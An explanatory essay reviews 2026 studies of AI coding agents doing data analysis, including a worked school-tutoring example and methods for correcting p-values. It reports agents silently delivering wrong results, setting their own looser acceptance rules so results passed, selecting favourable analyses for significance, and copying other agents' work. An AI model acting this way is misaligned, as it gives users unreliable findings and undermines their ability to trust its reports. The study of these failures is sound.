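In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, a data analysis agent that checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (69.8%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. In a typical case, the task was to show two top-five rankings side by side, and an agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together. The code ran and produced a tidy table, but with 25 rows instead of five.

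*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) found the same problem with a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and attempted each question three times under each of four conditions.

| What the model had | Programs that ran | Exactly right | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
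| The question and the name of the dataset | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also two more attempts if a program failed, with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The same extra attempts, without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description cut the number of runs with wrong filters from 39 of 90 to four, so a codebook is worth giving to an agent. The error messages improved accuracy no more than the extra attempts alone did, which makes sense because a program that selects the wrong age group produces no error message. The model had to write each program in one go with its reasoning turned off, and an agent that can explore the data first would probably do better.

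Some of the apparent errors came from the instructions. In an earlier version of the experiment, Necula did not tell the model how to label rankings and units, and the score in the third condition was 23.4 points lower. A user who cares about the form of the result needs to specify it.

Early mistakes do more damage in a long analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) turned public data science notebooks into 68 tasks with about 33 requests each. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. The most common failure was an otherwise correct step that used a wrong earlier result. Part of the drop came from later requests being harder, because they depended on more earlier results. But the agents also took fewer steps per request as the tasks went on,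 which left less room for checking.

Software work has a milder version of this problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build programs in stages, and they failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. The benchmark's hidden tests exposed those errors, but an analyst usually has nothing equivalent.

### Three published setups

Published setups for whole analyses combine the parts that earlier sections described separately. In two of the three setups below, the agent's task is to reproduce a published result, so its output can be compared with a known answer.

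Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline*, present SHARP, in which a researcher and Claude Code reproduce an analysis together.

1. The agent reads the paper, asks the researcher questions and proposes a plan, with ten tasks by default. Some tasks are checkpoints.
2. The researcher revises and approves the plan, and the agent turns it into a project file.
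3. The agent works on one task at a time. It learns the state of the work from the project file, a progress log and the Git history, so the researcher can pause between any two tasks.
4. Within a task, subagents extract details from the paper, write code and tests, handle the statistics and criticise the code.
5. At a checkpoint, the agent stops, summarises what it did, and explains how to run the code and where to look for errors. It continues once the researcher approves.

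Birk and colleagues used SHARP with Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce a particle physics classifier that picks out sprays of particles from top quarks. All three runs reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% in the original paper. On the most sensitive of the four measures, the runs scored 1,278, 1,188 and 1,147, compared with 1,262 in the original. Each run took about one working day.

The researcher sent 9, 24 and 31 messages in the three runs. A language model classed 3, 10 and 15 of these, respectively, as essential for matching the paper. Most of the others only steered the workflow, for example by asking for a commit. Anyone using a similar setup should expect to correct the agent's work at checkpoints as well as approve it.

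During development, a program once mistakenly loaded a dataset entry that reveals the correct label, which made the classification trivial. The automated tests did not catch the error, and recognizing that the result was too good required knowledge of the dataset.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, rely more on programs than on people. Their Paper-replication skill makes the agent list each computational claim in a paper as a target and write a rule for accepting it before judging any output. The agent works on one target at a time. A script records the command, outcome and output files of every substantive run. Other scripts reject any result that has no recorded run behind it, directly copies a figure from the paper, or is missing from the final report. The final check succeeds only when every target has passed.

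The project folder held everything the agent needed to resume, including the targets, its assumptions and its failed runs. If the agent stopped too early, it was sent a prepared message with instructions to reopen the folder, check the status and continue.

Codex with GPT-5.4 used the skill on four papers, three times each, without access to the original code. All 12 runs passed the gate and matched 158 targets in total. Each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. Hans and Bilionis then checked 39 numerical results against thresholds they set themselves from the papers, and 37 met them.

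The other two had still passed the gate because the agent had written its own acceptance rules, which were looser than the researchers' thresholds for these two targets. One had an error of 4.8% against the researchers' limit of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%. Writing a rule in advance stops the agent from adjusting it to fit a result but doesn't make the rule strict enough, so the user should write the rules for the results that matter most.

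Neither study compared its setup with a plain prompt, so neither shows how much the setup contributed. SHARP's evidence also comes from a single analysis.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a library of 163 skill files for 16 areas of research instead of a workflow. Many explain how to use a particular software package. Others contain conventions that an agent might otherwise ignore. For example, the skill on experimental design includes the rule "3 mice with 100 cells each is n = 3 (mice)", and one on laboratory methods requires acceptance criteria to be set before any data are collected.

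The library's makers acknowledge that they have no evidence that it improves results. They report no evaluation on research tasks and no figures on how often agents open the right skill. They wrote most of the skills themselves, usually starting from a language model's draft, and all the makers work or used to work for the company that maintains the library. The descriptions of all 163 skills take up 14,246 tokens, and the median example workflow names ten skills and needs 47,706 tokens before the agent opens any reference files. The makers recommend installing only the skills a project needs. An analyst could also copy rules from the library after someone who knows the field has checked them.

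### An example with 60 schools

In an invented example, a school district gives tutoring to 30 of its 60 schools and wants to know whether it helps. The schools have 12,000 pupils, and 840 of them lack a baseline score, meaning a test score from before the programme. The outcome is each pupil's gain between the baseline test and a later one. The district expects the agent to take six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What has to be true before the next step |
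|---|---|---|
| Check data | Counts pupils and schools, and looks for duplicates and impossible scores | The raw file has 12,000 different pupil IDs and 60 schools |
| Exclude | Removes pupils without a baseline score and lists them | 11,160 rows remain, and a person has approved the exclusions |
| Build variables | Adds each school's assignment and calculates the gains | There are still 11,160 rows, and 30 schools have tutoring |
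| Fit | Estimates the effect | The output names the school as the unit and counts 60 of them |
| Test robustness | Runs the alternatives listed in the plan | Every alternative has a result, whatever it shows |
| Report | Writes up the findings | The numbers match the results files, and a person has read the text |

The project instruction file contains only what the agent needs throughout:

```
# Tutoring trial
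- The district assigned whole schools to tutoring, not pupils. Every
  standard error, interval and test must account for school_id.
- Never change the files in raw/. Save new tables in derived/.
- Exclude pupils without a baseline score and nobody else. List them
  in derived/exclusions.csv.
- Use seed 4127 wherever a script draws random numbers.
- Read decisions.md at the start of a session and after compaction.
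  Add each new decision with its reason.
- If a check fails, stop and tell the user. Do not edit checks/.
```

The seed is the starting value for a random number generator, and the same seed gives the same random draws. The plan needs one because it includes a test that picks 30 schools at random to count as tutored, repeats this thousands of times, and measures how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

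The method for estimating the effect matters in only two of the six steps, so it goes in a skill file:

```
---
name: school-trial-effect
description: Estimates the effect of a programme assigned to whole
  schools. Use for any effect, interval or p-value in the tutoring
  trial. Not for simple counts of pupils or schools.
---
1. Find the outcome, exclusions and unit of assignment in
   decisions.md. If any of them is missing, stop and ask.
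2. Run `python scripts/fit.py --outcome gain_std --cluster school_id`.
   Do not write another model in its place.
3. Report the effect, its standard error, the 95% interval, and the
   numbers of schools and pupils.
4. If the script finds fewer than 60 schools, stop and tell the user.
```

The gate after the exclusion step is a short script:

```
import pandas as pd

raw = pd.read_csv("raw/pupils.csv")
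kept = pd.read_csv("derived/analysis.csv")
out = pd.read_csv("derived/exclusions.csv")
no_baseline = raw["baseline"].isna()

assert len(kept) == 11160
assert kept["pupil_id"].is_unique
assert set(kept["pupil_id"]) == set(raw.loc[~no_baseline, "pupil_id"])
assert set(out["pupil_id"]) == set(raw.loc[no_baseline, "pupil_id"])
assert kept["school_id"].nunique() == 60
```

The first check alone would miss some errors, because an agent could remove 840 pupils who do have a baseline score, or lose some pupils and duplicate others, and still end up with 11,160 rows. The script therefore also compares the IDs with those in the raw file. Like the gates described earlier, the script should run outside the agent's control.

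The decision log, decisions.md, records what the files cannot show:

```
- Exclude the 840 pupils without a baseline score.
  Why: the outcome is the gain since the baseline test.
  Checked: 7.2% missing in tutored schools, 6.8% in the others.
  Approved by the project lead before any model ran.
- Account for schools in every standard error.
  Why: the district's assignment list names schools, not pupils.
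- Robustness tests, chosen before the first result: compare school
  averages; use the later score for all 12,000 pupils; reshuffle the
  assignment of schools.
```

Some indirect evidence suggests that a record like this helps. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a second model that records the constraints, the versions of each variable and the conclusions so far, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on LongDS-Bench rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. But the researchers had trained the second model for the job, and it also checked new results against the record and prompted repairs. A plain text file does neither, so its benefit could be much smaller.

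### What one lost rule does

Suppose the first rule is missing from the instruction file, perhaps because the user typed it in the conversation instead and a compaction summary left it out. If the agent also lacks the skill, it fits an ordinary model to 11,160 pupils as if the district had assigned each of them separately. The checks on the first three steps all pass because the table is correct.

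The agent reports an effect of 0.08. It standardised the outcome by dividing the gains by their standard deviation, a measure of how much pupils differ. This means tutored pupils gained 0.08 standard deviations more than the others.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate would typically vary if the district repeated the whole study. With 5,580 pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the agent calculates

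√(1/5,580 + 1/5,580) ≈ 0.019.

The z value is the effect divided by its standard error, here 0.08 / 0.019 ≈ 4.2. By convention, a z value above about 2 counts as statistically significant, so the agent reports strong evidence that tutoring works.

However, pupils in the same school share teachers, a neighbourhood and much else, so their results tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between schools. In this example it is 0.10. The 186 pupils in a school therefore provide much less information than 186 unrelated pupils would. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error. For schools of equal size, with m pupils each and an intraclass correlation of ρ, it is

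1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 185 × 0.10 = 19.5.

The standard error grows by the square root of 19.5, which is about 4.4.

| | Ignoring schools | Accounting for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Standard error | 0.019 | 0.084 |
| z | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| p-value | 0.00002 | 0.34 |
| 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.24 |

The 11,160 pupils provide about as much information as 572 independent pupils would. Testing more pupils in the same schools would barely improve the estimate's precision, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.082 with 60 schools. The corrected result is inconclusive, not evidence that tutoring fails, because the interval still includes effects that the district might find worthwhile.

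If tutoring had no effect, the calculation that ignores schools would still give a significant result about 66% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as treating observations as independent when they are not. *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial* (2026) reports similar results from simulated field trials. Models that treated neighbouring measurements as independent gave false positives in 46–55% of tests, and averaging the measurements first reduced this to 4–7%.

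People, like agents, sometimes fail to account for the level at which a treatment was assigned. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents reanalyse ten published studies in many defensible ways. In two of the studies, the decisive choice was whether to account for that level. Only 3% of the valid analyses of one study and 9% of the other's found a significant effect in the published direction. Agents also judged which analyses were valid, though they did so before producing any estimates.

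The mistake is hard to spot in a report because the effect does not change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on language models that had the same problem with repeated answers to one prompt, recommends building the right unit into the calculation instead of checking for it afterwards. In the tutoring example, fit.py should stop with an error if nobody names a cluster column. A second script can then average the gains within each school and compare the 30 tutored schools with the other 30. When schools are the same size, this also gives a standard error of about 0.084, so a large difference between the two methods would indicate a problem.

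### What a script can check and what a person has to judge

Yan and colleagues tested the limits of automatic checks. Their own system, RADAR, makes an agent declare the inputs of each data operation so that a program can compare them with the data. If a column contains only the values "USA" and "Canada", for example, the program rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the real values. It also rejects certain joins when the agent hasn't specified which rows belong together.

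RADAR produced 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. The two systems differ in other ways, but turning off only the checks and repairs raised RADAR's count to 377. Among delivered answers, the share with a wrong transformation, such as a bad join, fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but the share with the wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a filter matches nothing, but it usually can't tell whether the user meant a different group of people.

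The tutoring example divides in much the same way:

| Subject | What a script can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts | The right number of rows and the right IDs remain | Whether the count in the plan is the right one |
| Joins | No pupil disappears or appears twice, and each school has one assignment | Whether both files describe the same schools in the same year |
| Clustering | The model used school_id and found 60 schools | Whether the district really assigned schools, and not classes or year groups |
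| Seeds | A second run with the same seed gives the same numbers | How much variation between different seeds is acceptable |
| The question | The outcome is the one named in the plan | Whether a gain in test scores is what the district needs to know |
| Exclusions | The agent removed only pupils without a baseline score | Why those scores are missing, and whether leaving the pupils out distorts the comparison |
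| Causal assumptions | The two groups had similar baseline scores | Whether anything other than tutoring could explain the difference |

The exclusions show why both columns are necessary. In the log, 7.2% of baseline scores are missing in tutored schools and 6.8% in the others, which is reassuring. If the figures were 12% and 2%, the total would still be 840 and the analysis would still pass the gate, even though the tutored schools might have left their weakest pupils out of the first test. A script can print the two percentages and stop when they differ by more than a set amount, but someone who knows the schools has to find out why they differ.

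The causal assumptions depend even more on knowledge from outside the data. If the district chose the 30 schools by lottery, the comparison is fair on average. If head teachers volunteered, the tutored schools may have had more energetic leadership, and their pupils might have gained more even without tutoring. Similar baseline scores would not rule that out. The data also might not show whether some of the other schools had hired their own tutors.

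Even choosing a standard statistical test can require a person. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that had to decide whether a new type of blade met a quality target. The agent used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and reported strong evidence with a p-value of 0.006. The expected answer came from a different test. The automatic inspector confirmed that the code ran, and the grader detected that the answers differed, but neither could identify why.

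A person can best judge the exclusions, the unit of assignment and the choice of test before the fit step, because someone who has already seen a z value of 4.2 may find it harder to question the assumptions behind it. In the tutoring example, the reviewer would read decisions.md and a page of counts by school and group, which should take much less time than reviewing all the code.

Rerunning the analysis does not replace this review. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined software fixes that failed without warning and found that a model's five wrong attempts at a task were nearly identical because it misread the task the same way each time. An agent that mistakes pupils for the unit of assignment could likewise report a z value of 4.2 in every run.

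## Whether agents reach the same findings from the same data

Agents can reach different findings on repeated runs, even when no run contains an obvious mistake, because most datasets allow several reasonable analyses of the same question.

### How careful analysts come to disagree

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes two well-known experiments with human analysts. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams test whether dark-skinned soccer players get more red cards than light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

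Agents also reach different findings from the same data. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 agent analyses of three datasets, using four models from 2025. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, and a second model screened out invalid work. On a question about television news and political views, the remaining estimates still ranged from negative to positive.

Gao and Xiao traced such differences to individual choices. They gave six questions about ten years of trading in one investment fund to 150 Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because the question did not specify whether to measure volume in dollars or shares.

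The table shows the spread of three sets of estimates, measured as the width of the middle half in percentage points a year. The last column gives the range of widths within groups of agents that made the same choice.

| Question | Most influential choice | All 150 agents | Agents that chose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithms or raw values | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
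| Market efficiency | Which statistic, and whether to ignore its sign | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |

Settling one choice would remove nearly all the disagreement about volume but little of the disagreement about efficiency, where several choices matter.

### What counts as consistent

Two runs can agree on the method, the estimate or the conclusion. How much agreement to expect depends on what the user has decided. If a plan fixes every choice, two runs should produce the same number, apart from differences caused by random draws. If the plan leaves choices open, differences between runs show how much the answer depends on those choices, and forcing the runs to agree would hide that.

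Agents may also agree because they share a habit. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic regression method. In an earlier study, 58% of human teams worked with relative changes instead, which none of the agents tried. Every Opus agent chose the same kind of statistic for market efficiency, while 87% of Sonnet agents chose a different one. A user who ran only Opus would have seen complete agreement on that choice.

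Agents can also agree because they copy. When Gao and Xiao gave the agents written reviews from other agents, many revised their analyses, but the spread hardly changed. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80–99% among those that converged on the same type of measure. Much of this was imitation. A good argument for one measure of trading volume would have moved the agents mostly in one direction, but 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

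### Two agents and 20 human teams

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 independent runs, from planning the analysis to writing the conclusion. The researchers compared these runs with 20 teams drawn at random from the original 73.

Most teams and runs estimated the effect in several ways. In the table, each of these is a specification, and the percentages weight each team or run equally.

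| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 (from the full study) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The runs agreed more on their conclusions than on their estimates. Eighteen of the 20 Claude Code runs and 17 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis, although most of the significant estimates favoured it.

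The study covered seven outcomes: six survey questions, on matters such as jobs and health care, and a scale that combined them. The agents' estimates did not differ significantly from the human teams' on jobs, unemployment or income differences. This does not prove that the distributions match, but a large bias on these three outcomes seems unlikely. Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched than the human teams' on housing, health and the combined scale. Codex's differed from the human teams' on old-age support and the combined scale. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

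The researchers also tested whether agents could reproduce 72 coefficients from the 2014 paper that started the debate. They ran each agent ten times at each of five levels of information. An exact match required the right significance marker and two numbers correct to three decimal places.

With only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly and Codex matched 1.1%. They did much better on direction and significance, which Claude Code got right for 68.6% of coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. When the agents also had the published results, Codex matched 39.4% exactly and Claude Code stayed below 1%. With the original code, both matched 100%.

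Missing documentation caused most of the persistent errors the researchers examined. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned four decisions about the sample that were made in the code. One was how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income data that, like −99 in the survey project, can be mistaken for a real value. An agent's handling of these decisions could change the sample for an outcome by up to about 1,000 people.

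### Whether agents make research more uniform

Some researchers worry that if many people use the same few models, their analyses will become more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that this did not happen with methods. They report that Codex's methods were as diverse as those of the human teams, and Claude Code's were more diverse.

The evidence for Codex is weaker than this suggests, because Codex produced about as many specifications as the human teams but they were more alike. The researchers coded 174 possible choices and, for each pair of specifications, divided the number of choices found in both by the number found in at least one. The median ratio was about 0.45 for pairs of human specifications and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex.

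Claude Code's main specification usually included both the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving. None of the 342 human specifications combined the two in this way. Both agents also varied the choice of countries less than people did. Replacing 20 teams with 20 runs of one agent would therefore lose some of the human variety, even if the overall conclusion stayed the same.

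### Why looking at the data first matters

Even if every run reports the same result, its p-value may be misleading. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the test without looking at the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* (November 2026) that agents usually inspect the data before choosing an analysis.

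Suppose an agent studies whether a higher minimum wage affects employment, and it can report the result for either teenagers or adults. In reality there is no effect on either group. Each test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent and the agent reports whichever p-value is smaller, the chance of a false positive is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. For a standard test, a 95% interval excludes zero when the p-value is below 0.05, so the reported interval would wrongly exclude zero 9.75% of the time. Choosing to focus on teenagers because their numbers look more interesting is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't looking for a significant result.

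Agents can search through many analyses for a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The request encouraged selection, so these rates are weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it has to answer one specific question. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but the correction was not enough because they had also used the data to decide which tests to run.

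### Replaying the agent to correct a p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues use the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first analysis. Their correction works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, states which model and hypothesis it tested, and saves its code.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples and run the saved code on each. They separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the original from those where it is larger.
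3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. If the agent chooses that analysis more often when the result looks good, they raise the p-value accordingly.

If p is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the same analysis, and a₀ is the share of the others on which it does, the corrected value is

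p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

In the example with two groups, suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03 for teenagers. It would choose teenagers 98.5% of the time when their p-value is 0.03 or less, but only 50% of the time overall. The ratio of these two rates is 1.97, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 1.97 ≈ 0.059.

The researchers applied the method to data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Only New Jersey had raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna, running in Codex, for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses it could justify. The agent reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

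Luna chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable replays (12.6%) and in 133 of 1,850 other replays (7.2%). It was 1.72 times as likely to choose the analysis when the result looked good as it was overall. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper confidence bound of 0.052, so the result no longer passed the researchers' stricter test. The corrected p-values for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol were 0.051 and 0.053.

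Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selective reporting on these data. When it analyzed the full dataset, it did not lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data. It mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data made little difference. It also reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

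Comparing runs on the same data can miss an agent's tendency to choose analyses for their favourable results. In a separate test on the immigration data, Luna tried six outcomes and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". When the researchers reran it on the full dataset, 13 of 20 runs led with the same analysis. These runs may have agreed because Luna could see in each one which estimate was clearest. On subsamples, Luna chose the analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was favourable as it did overall. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result remained significant.

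The m-value, a measure from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), estimates how often other plausible analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. It was 0.23 for the immigration result, so this measure did not flag the result either. The m-value shows whether a result is unusual among possible analyses, but not whether the agent chose it for its significance.

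The replay method reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1% in Luna's simulated trials, but it can take many replays, such as the 3,000 used for Card and Krueger's data. Open-ended prompts can also make it hard to get the same analysis twice. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 640 replays. The method also relies on agents to report their analyses accurately, and it can't correct for a user who keeps changing the prompt after seeing results.

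Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the whole analysis in advance would avoid the selection, but they want agents to remain free to explore. For a user with a specific question, a plan set in advance is probably better. In trials with a moderate real effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time, while the replay test found a significant result only 49.5% of the time, partly because agents sometimes chose an outcome other than employment.

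### Reproducing cancer studies and changing their choices

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (October 2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues split the findings of 20 papers based on a large US cancer registry into 2,190 claims. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of them, where a numerical claim counted as reproduced if the error was at most 5%. Another 3.5% were off by 5% to 10%, and the remaining 420 claims counted as not reproduced. A model classified the reasons for these failures, and the researchers checked its classifications against the saved evidence.

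| Reason for failure | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data, or differences such as revised records | 251 | 59.8% |
| Error by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper and documentation did not fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Agent had to approximate software it did not have | 28 | 6.7% |
| Suspected error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.2% |

Known errors by the agent affected about 2% of all claims. Even if the agent also caused every unexplained failure, it would account for under 18% of the failures. Better instructions could have prevented some of these errors but could not have supplied missing records.

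The researchers then tested whether reasonable changes to the analysis would alter the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced. An agent listed up to 20 choices in each paper, such as which patients to include, and proposed alternatives. It first checked that the original analysis still gave the known result, then changed one choice at a time, keeping everything else fixed. Four models followed this procedure, and Codex and Claude Code also tested alternatives without such a detailed script.

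At least one of these six analysts flagged a potentially major change in 55 of the findings (9.5%), but more than one analyst flagged only 14. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten flagged cases. Nine did not show that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion, and one needed further review. For example, in a study of bone cancer survival, an alternative definition added 3,974 records and reversed a conclusion, but that definition probably included patients with other diseases.

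The findings look fairly robust, but changing one choice at a time can miss the effect of changing two together. Gao and Xiao, who tested combinations, found that no valid analysis supported the published conclusions of two of their ten management studies. Subject matter may also explain some of the difference, since many of the cancer papers report rates and trends, which often leave less room for choice than estimates of cause and effect.

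### What changing the instructions does

Several experiments varied what agents were told and then compared their findings:

| Instruction | Models | Effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a persona with a view on the question | Sonnet 4.6 | Estimates moved towards the persona's view |
| The same, in a later repeat of the immigration test | Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | No shift towards the persona's view |
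| Select results that support the hypothesis | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Supportive conclusions rose from 2 to 18 of 20 runs for Opus, and from 3 to 5 for GPT-5.5 |
| Estimate one specified quantity | Four models from 2025 | Wide disagreement remained |
| Follow one human team's written method, with freedom to deviate | Models not specified | Estimates clustered around the team's result |
| Use the original code | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Every run gave the same coefficients |

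Miao and colleagues gave agents personas with opposing views on four research questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. It persisted even when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate. The reports showed little sign of a problem, since 86% passed a review by another model. But when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test, the effect appeared with Sonnet 4.6 but not with the two newer models.

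The effect on Claude Code was much larger when Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked it for supportive results. Its estimates barely changed, but its conclusions did. The researchers attribute this mainly to plans that omitted a rule for deciding when the evidence supports the hypothesis, but their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Twelve of the 20 plans had no such rule, so even if all 12 of those runs reached a supportive conclusion, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. An agent's own rule may offer little protection if the user has already asked for a particular answer.

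**There is very little direct evidence that an agent's setup makes its analyses more consistent.** No published experiment appears to have tested whether findings vary less across runs when the agent has a fixed plan, a skill file or a project instruction file. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared two prompting strategies across six models, but leaves open whether more specific prompts would affect the results.

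In the closest test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents a human team's method for the soccer data. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, but the researchers do not report how much the method narrowed the spread. They also tested only one method, and the models had probably seen the dataset's published findings in training.

The indirect evidence is stronger. Agents that made the same choice about trading volume got nearly the same answer, and agents with the original code reproduced its result exactly. A plan will therefore probably reduce the spread of findings if it names the choices that matter most and the agent follows it. How much it would help in a typical analysis is unknown, and the effect of skill files on the spread is untested.

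A plan should also specify which result answers the question. In the June study, every Claude Code run estimated more specifications than its own plan listed, 2.6 times as many on average. Extra checks can be useful, but they also give the agent more results to choose from when it writes the conclusion.

### When every run repeats the plan's mistake

A fixed plan can make runs agree on a wrong answer, as it would if the plan for the tutoring trial wrongly named pupils as the unit of assignment. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have had a milder effect. They asked the agents for an average change per year, which may be one reason all 150 estimated trends the same way.

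Letting the agents choose their own analyses would not reliably expose such a mistake, because runs of the same model also tend to make similar choices. A written plan at least lets someone see the choice before the analysis starts and correct it once for every run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that plans matter more when runs are cheap, because cost no longer discourages people from trying one analysis after another. It also accepts that no single study can show that a finding holds across all reasonable analyses.

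A sensible compromise is to fix the main analysis and a short list of alternatives in advance, then have a few separate runs answer the question without seeing the plan. The user should label anything new from these runs as exploratory. It helps to use models from more than one company, because their default choices differ. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. The extra runs also need to be isolated from one another, because in early trials without isolation, some agents found and copied other agents' work.

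If the extra runs differ from the plan, someone has to find the choice that caused the difference and decide which version answers the question. A majority vote would mostly reflect the models' habits. If 12 runs of the tutoring analysis treated pupils as the unit of assignment and three used schools, the three would be right, because the district assigned tutoring by school.

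## Testing whether a setup makes the agent more consistent

Little published evidence covers consistency, so a user who wants to know whether a setup helps has to test it by running the same tasks several times with and without the setup.

### Measures for repeated runs

In this table, s is the chance that one run of a task succeeds, and r is the chance that the agent follows one rule throughout a run.

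| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ | s = 0.8, k = 5: 99.97% |
| All k runs succeed (pass^k) | sᵏ | s = 0.8, k = 5: 33% |
| One run keeps all R rules | rᴿ | r = 0.95, R = 12: 54% |
| Spread of estimates | Width of the middle half | From 0.06 to 0.10: 0.04 |
| Agreement on the conclusion | Runs with the most common conclusion, divided by all runs | 16 of 20: 80% |

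For data analysis, pass^k is usually the more useful of the first two measures, because picking the best of five runs requires a way to recognise the right answer, which an analyst seldom has.

The first two formulas apply to one task at a time, so they don't work with an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the rest. Its average is 80%, and raising that to the fifth power gives 33%, but it would succeed five times out of five on about 54% of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Raising that to the fifth power gives 10%, but the measured pass^5 was 49.1%.

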